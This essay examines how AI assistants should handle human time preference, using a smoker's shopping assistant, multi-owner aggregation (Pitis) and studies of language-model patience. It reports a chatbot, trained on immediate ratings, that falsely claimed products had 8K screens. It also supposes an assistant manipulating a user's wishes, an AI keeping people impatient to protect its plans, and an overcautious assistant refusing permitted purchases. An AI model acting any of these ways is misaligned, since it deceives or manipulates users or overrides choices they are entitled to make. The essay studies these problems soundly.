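A learner that has solved these problems and knows exactly how a person discounts still has to decide what to do for that person. Suppose Frank, a smoker who wants to quit, has a software assistant that does his shopping. An ordinary cigarette gives him 3 units of pleasure immediately and causes 8 units of ill health twenty years later. His cigarette after Sunday lunch does the same harm but gives him 5 units of pleasure. Frank halves the weight of everything that isn't happening today, and halves it again if it is twenty years away. The harm therefore counts as 2 to him both on the day he smokes and the day before, while the pleasure counts in full only on the day he smokes.

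| Point of view | Ordinary cigarette | Sunday cigarette |
|---|---|---|
| Frank, as he reaches for it | 3 − 2 = 1 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Frank, planning the day before | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 | 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 |
| All times count equally | 3 − 8 = −5 | 5 − 8 = −3 |

So Frank smokes every day, plans to smoke only on Sundays, and would give up completely if he didn't discount.

### Four ways to act for Frank

An assistant could follow a smoker's present choices and buy cigarettes whenever he asks. This needs no theory about which of his preferences are real. But it makes quitting harder, because he can satisfy a craving without walking to the shop.

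The assistant could follow Frank's earlier plans and buy cigarettes only for Sundays. Frank would probably agree to this in advance, just as Strotz chose to have his salary spread over the year. But people sometimes have good reasons to drop a plan. If a doctor tells Frank that he has a year to live, the harm in twenty years no longer matters, and an assistant that still refused him a weekday cigarette would be cruel. The assistant has to distinguish a change of mind caused by news from one caused only by the cigarette being close. It also has to choose among his plans, since at eighteen he may have planned to smoke for life.

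Another option is to do what Frank would endorse on reflection. The table has no row for this because the answer depends on what reflection changes. If he pictured the illness vividly and stopped giving it less weight for being twenty years away, the harm would count as 4 the day before, and he would plan to give up Sundays too. If he pictured it and still gave it less weight, he would keep Sundays. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) treats this approach as a partial solution that works when people's preferences change because they learn something, but not when their values change without their becoming better informed.

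Finally, the assistant could weigh all times equally and never buy cigarettes. It would then need to know only how good or bad things are for Frank, not how patient he is. But Frank wants his Sunday cigarette at lunch and also wanted it the day before, so the assistant would be overruling a preference he never changes. To justify that, its designer has to claim that the mere fact that something is sooner gives Frank no reason to care more about it, and that claim rests largely on intuition.

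The assistant can help Frank avoid weekday cigarettes without its designer having to settle the dispute about Sundays. Frank's plans, what he would probably conclude on reflection, and giving equal weight to all times all count against smoking on weekdays.

### Should machines copy human impatience?

People on LessWrong argued about this around 2010 while discussing coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more carefully. One commenter pointed out that people's values refer to the present as well as to themselves, so Archimedes may care most about his own time and we may care most about ours. On this view, an AI in 2100 should mainly serve the people alive then. They would have some interest in 2110 and less in 2200, which people in the 2190s could look after.

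Tim Tyler replied that most discounting is instrumental, meaning that it serves other aims. People may die before a reward arrives, they age, and they can't predict or control the distant future well. A machine built only to achieve results will allow for these factors without a discount rate. For example, a chess program built only to win doesn't spend its first move studying positions with promoted pawns. Tyler thought copying human discounting would only build in a human limitation. He imagined an ethics graduate asking weather forecasters to make their computer less far-sighted so that it would better reflect human values.

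The commenter's position needs three premises:

1. Some human discounting is a preference held for its own sake.
2. People would keep that preference if they knew more and thought more carefully.
3. A machine that acts for people should adopt the preferences they would keep.

The evidence on human discounting leaves a little room for a preference of this kind. The commenter accepted that evolution may have made people impatient for instrumental reasons, but replied that their impatience is no less fundamental to them. That seems right, but it doesn't show that people would still be impatient after reflection. Ramsey, who blamed impatience on a weak imagination, would presumably have expected it to disappear.

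Tyler has to assume that most discounting is instrumental, that a machine can work out the instrumental part for itself, and that the rest isn't worth keeping. Most of the evidence fits the first assumption. The second is probably true too, as long as the machine considers the person's circumstances and not its own, because Frank will age even if the machine doesn't. Copying the discount could even be harmful. Suppose Ada gives a pleasure due next year a weight of 0.9 only because there is a 10 per cent chance it won't happen. A machine that copies the 0.9 as a taste and then allows for the risk counts the risk twice, and gives the pleasure a weight of 0.81. If someone guarantees the pleasure, Ada's weight rises to 1, but the machine's rises only to 0.9.

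None of this shows that we should discard any remaining impatience. Tyler expected people to abandon it as they had cannibalism and slavery, which is a judgement about its value, and the commenter concluded that the two had different values. The weather computer doesn't settle the question, because it can forecast the weather three months ahead without anyone caring about that weather as much as today's.

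They disagreed less about method. The commenter wanted the AI to estimate its discount rate from people and revise it as they live longer or change in other ways, and didn't want designers to fix it in advance, least of all at zero. A learned rate can respond to evidence, but it makes plans less stable. Suppose that in 2040 the AI uses a discount factor of 0.9 a year, so it plans to take a benefit of 100 in 2050 over one of 108 in 2051. If people have become more patient by 2050 and it now uses 0.95, it will wait for the 108. In 2040 the AI would have a reason to prevent this, either by binding itself to its plan or by keeping people impatient.

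### Two people and one robot

A machine that serves several people has a further problem, even if it knows how each of them discounts. Imagine a household robot that works for Alice and her husband Bob. Every day it can either entertain them or repair the house. Alice cares only about entertainment, which gives her 0.5 units of utility a day, and her discount factor is 0.5. Bob cares only about repairs, which give him 0.3 units a day, and his discount factor is 0.9. The robot adds up their valuations:

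| Plan | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertain for ever | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Repair for ever | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Entertain for one day, then repair | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Entertain for two days, then repair | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The robot entertains them today and plans to start the repairs tomorrow. But the same table applies tomorrow, so it puts off the repairs again. It ends up entertaining them forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

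The numbers come from *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023), where they describe one person torn between play and work. Pitis proves that the problem is general. Suppose the robot and both its owners maximise expected utility and never change their minds without new information, and the robot is indifferent between two plans whenever both owners are. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the robot's valuation must be a weighted sum of theirs, with fixed weights. A day's delay multiplies Alice's part of the sum by 0.5 and Bob's by 0.9. A single discount factor for the robot would have to equal both numbers to match the effect of delay on every plan, which is impossible. So no ordinary reward function, which depends only on the current situation and action, can combine their preferences consistently.

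Pitis solves this by multiplying each owner's weight by that owner's discount factor every day, so that the weights depend on what has already happened. On the second day, Alice's weight is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.9. Repairing from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while another day of entertainment followed by repairs is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the robot starts the repairs. It has to store only one extra number per owner. The solution doesn't determine the robot's overall discount factor, and Pitis regards the choice of that factor as a normative question.

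This is hard on Alice, because after ten days Bob's weight is about 357 times hers, although she would enjoy an evening's entertainment as much as ever. The couple's preferences on the first day decide everything that follows. As a compromise, Pitis suggests moving the weights partway back to their starting values each day, so that old preferences gradually lose influence. Frank's assistant could likewise give more weight to the plan he made last week than to the one he made at eighteen.

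Weighing all times equally would avoid the impossibility, because Alice and Bob would then have the same discount factor. Pitis notes that an "objective" time preference would have this effect, but it would impose on people a preference that differs from the one they express.

### Ratings before and after the consequences

When developers train chatbots, they already have to choose which moment's preferences count. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that people would rate highly. Raters usually judge an answer before they know its consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one version of a shopping chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings that took simulated consequences into account. A language model simulated the customers during training.

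They then tested both versions on 200 people, who needed a product with a particular feature, such as an 8K screen, and had to ask the chatbot about it. The participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether they had bought the right product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
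| Benefit to the customer, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Training on immediate ratings had taught the chatbot to exaggerate. In one example, it claimed that two products had 8K screens when neither did.

This is a good reason to collect ratings later, but it isn't evidence that raters are impatient. Even a perfectly patient customer would be pleased with a chatbot that lied convincingly about a screen. Frank, by contrast, already knows what cigarettes do to him. Later ratings can also be biased, because people care less about pleasures that are over. When Frank is ill in twenty years, he may regret even the Sunday cigarettes he planned, like Callender's weekend spender on Monday morning. An assistant that learned only from such regrets would allow him very few pleasures.

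### When the system changes what people want

An assistant may also make its users more or less patient. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Li and Yin on how AI increases people's impatience when they make decisions. A system that learned its discount rate from users it had made more impatient would partly be copying its own effect on them.

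*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) summarises Micah Carroll and colleagues' analysis of how different training methods treat changing preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning favours the preferences people had when they demonstrated a task. Training on human feedback favours the preferences they have after an interaction, and recommendation systems favour whatever holds their attention now. Carroll and colleagues also considered a cautious rule, which allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing when judged by every preference the person might have. Doing nothing always satisfies this rule, and Kanwal and Tran expect it would often be the only thing the rule recommended.

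Kanwal and Tran think systems can't avoid influencing people, so they propose limits on that influence. One limits how much people regret what happened when they look back at the end of a period. Another limits conflict within a person, such as between Frank's craving and his view of himself as someone who is quitting.

The assistant could satisfy both by talking Frank out of wanting to quit, which is why Kanwal and Tran also want a limit on manipulation. The regret test also depends on when the period ends, since Frank may miss smoking after a week and be ill after twenty years. Their formula for inner conflict has an optional discount factor, so a designer who uses the formula still has to decide how much later conflicts matter.

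### How patient are language models?

Language models already advise people on saving and spending, and several studies have measured how patient their answers are. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries and found the models near the patient end of the range. Four of them had discount factors above 1, meaning they gave later money more weight than earlier money. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) found that a standard model of lifetime saving matches language models' advice when the discount factor is 1.034. With that factor, utility in twenty years counts for almost twice as much as utility now.

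*Artificial Finance* treats discount factors above 1 as economically senseless, though the discounted utility formula allows them. A better reason to doubt them is that the models may not be weighing the future at all. In *AI Financial Advice*, 31 per cent of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10 per cent, and over 98 per cent of the withdrawals were no more than 4 per cent of assets, in line with a popular rule for pensioners. Following simple rules like these can look like extreme patience, just as poor foresight can look like impatience.

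Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, also found language models more patient than people. With hyperbolic discounting, a reward lost half its value after about 77 days for people and more than 200 days for the models. But Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, was inconsistent. They asked it to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years. Only the $20,000 could arrive in time, but the model chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Leading commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested didn't become steadily more willing to wait as the reward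 for waiting grew and the delay shrank. For such models, a discount rate summarises a set of answers rather than a stable attitude.

Frank needs an assistant that can apply the time preference he gives it, whatever preference its own answers show. *EconEvals* (2025) tests this by asking models to choose between $100 now and more money later for a user who has specified an annual interest rate. Mazyaki and colleagues told twelve models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini adjusted their choices strongly in the right direction, while GPT-4o's choices shifted in the wrong direction. These are old models, and the results with deadlines suggest that stronger models handle explicit instructions about time much better.

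None of the twelve models changed its choices when told to answer as a human living in Iran, the United States or Europe. Mazyaki and colleagues consider this a failure to personalise, but an assistant that guessed Frank's patience from his country would be stereotyping him.

### Good assistants and loyal ones

Tan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, and these preferences change, conflict and leave some options unranked. Learning a reward function can be good enough for a narrow task such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade quality against cost. A general assistant should instead meet standards for a good assistant that society would have to agree on. Tan and colleagues suggest it would admit its uncertainty about what a person wants, leave hard choices to them, and avoid manipulating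 them. It would also recognise that someone's values can take priority over their immediate requests.

This gives the assistant a reason to remind Frank on a weekday that he is trying to quit. It helps less with Sundays, because the designer still has to decide when a value outranks a request and how much Frank's present enjoyment matters compared with his health at sixty.

Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, look to the law for such standards. A fiduciary, such as a doctor, lawyer or trustee, has a legal duty to serve someone with loyalty and care. Loyalty can mean obeying that person's instructions or acting in their best interests. Benthall and Shekman favour best interests for AI, since nobody can give a complex system complete instructions. For example, an email provider may keep deleted messages for a while in case the user deleted them by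 mistake. An assistant could similarly wait an hour before ordering Frank's weekday cigarettes.

Their checklist for designers also covers whether the system discounts future rewards and by how much, and they think an adviser may be useful in correcting inconsistent preferences. They suggest that a system could learn what a client values by assuming one level of patience, then recommend what a more patient person with the same values would do. For addictive services, they imagine a court adopting a "prudent user rule", under which a company would be negligent if it treated heavy use as a sign of what is good for its users. By that standard, Frank's daily orders wouldn't show that smoking is in his interest. Such a rule limits what the assistant may do for Frank without implying that his preferences are irrational.

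To recommend more patience, a system must know what the user would value if they discounted the future less, which their behaviour may not reveal. It could easily mistake Dev, who just likes having a gym card, for Cleo, who wants to be fit, and tell him to exercise for benefits he doesn't care about. So a system that is more patient than its users is safer when it gives them advice, which they can ignore, than when it acts for them.
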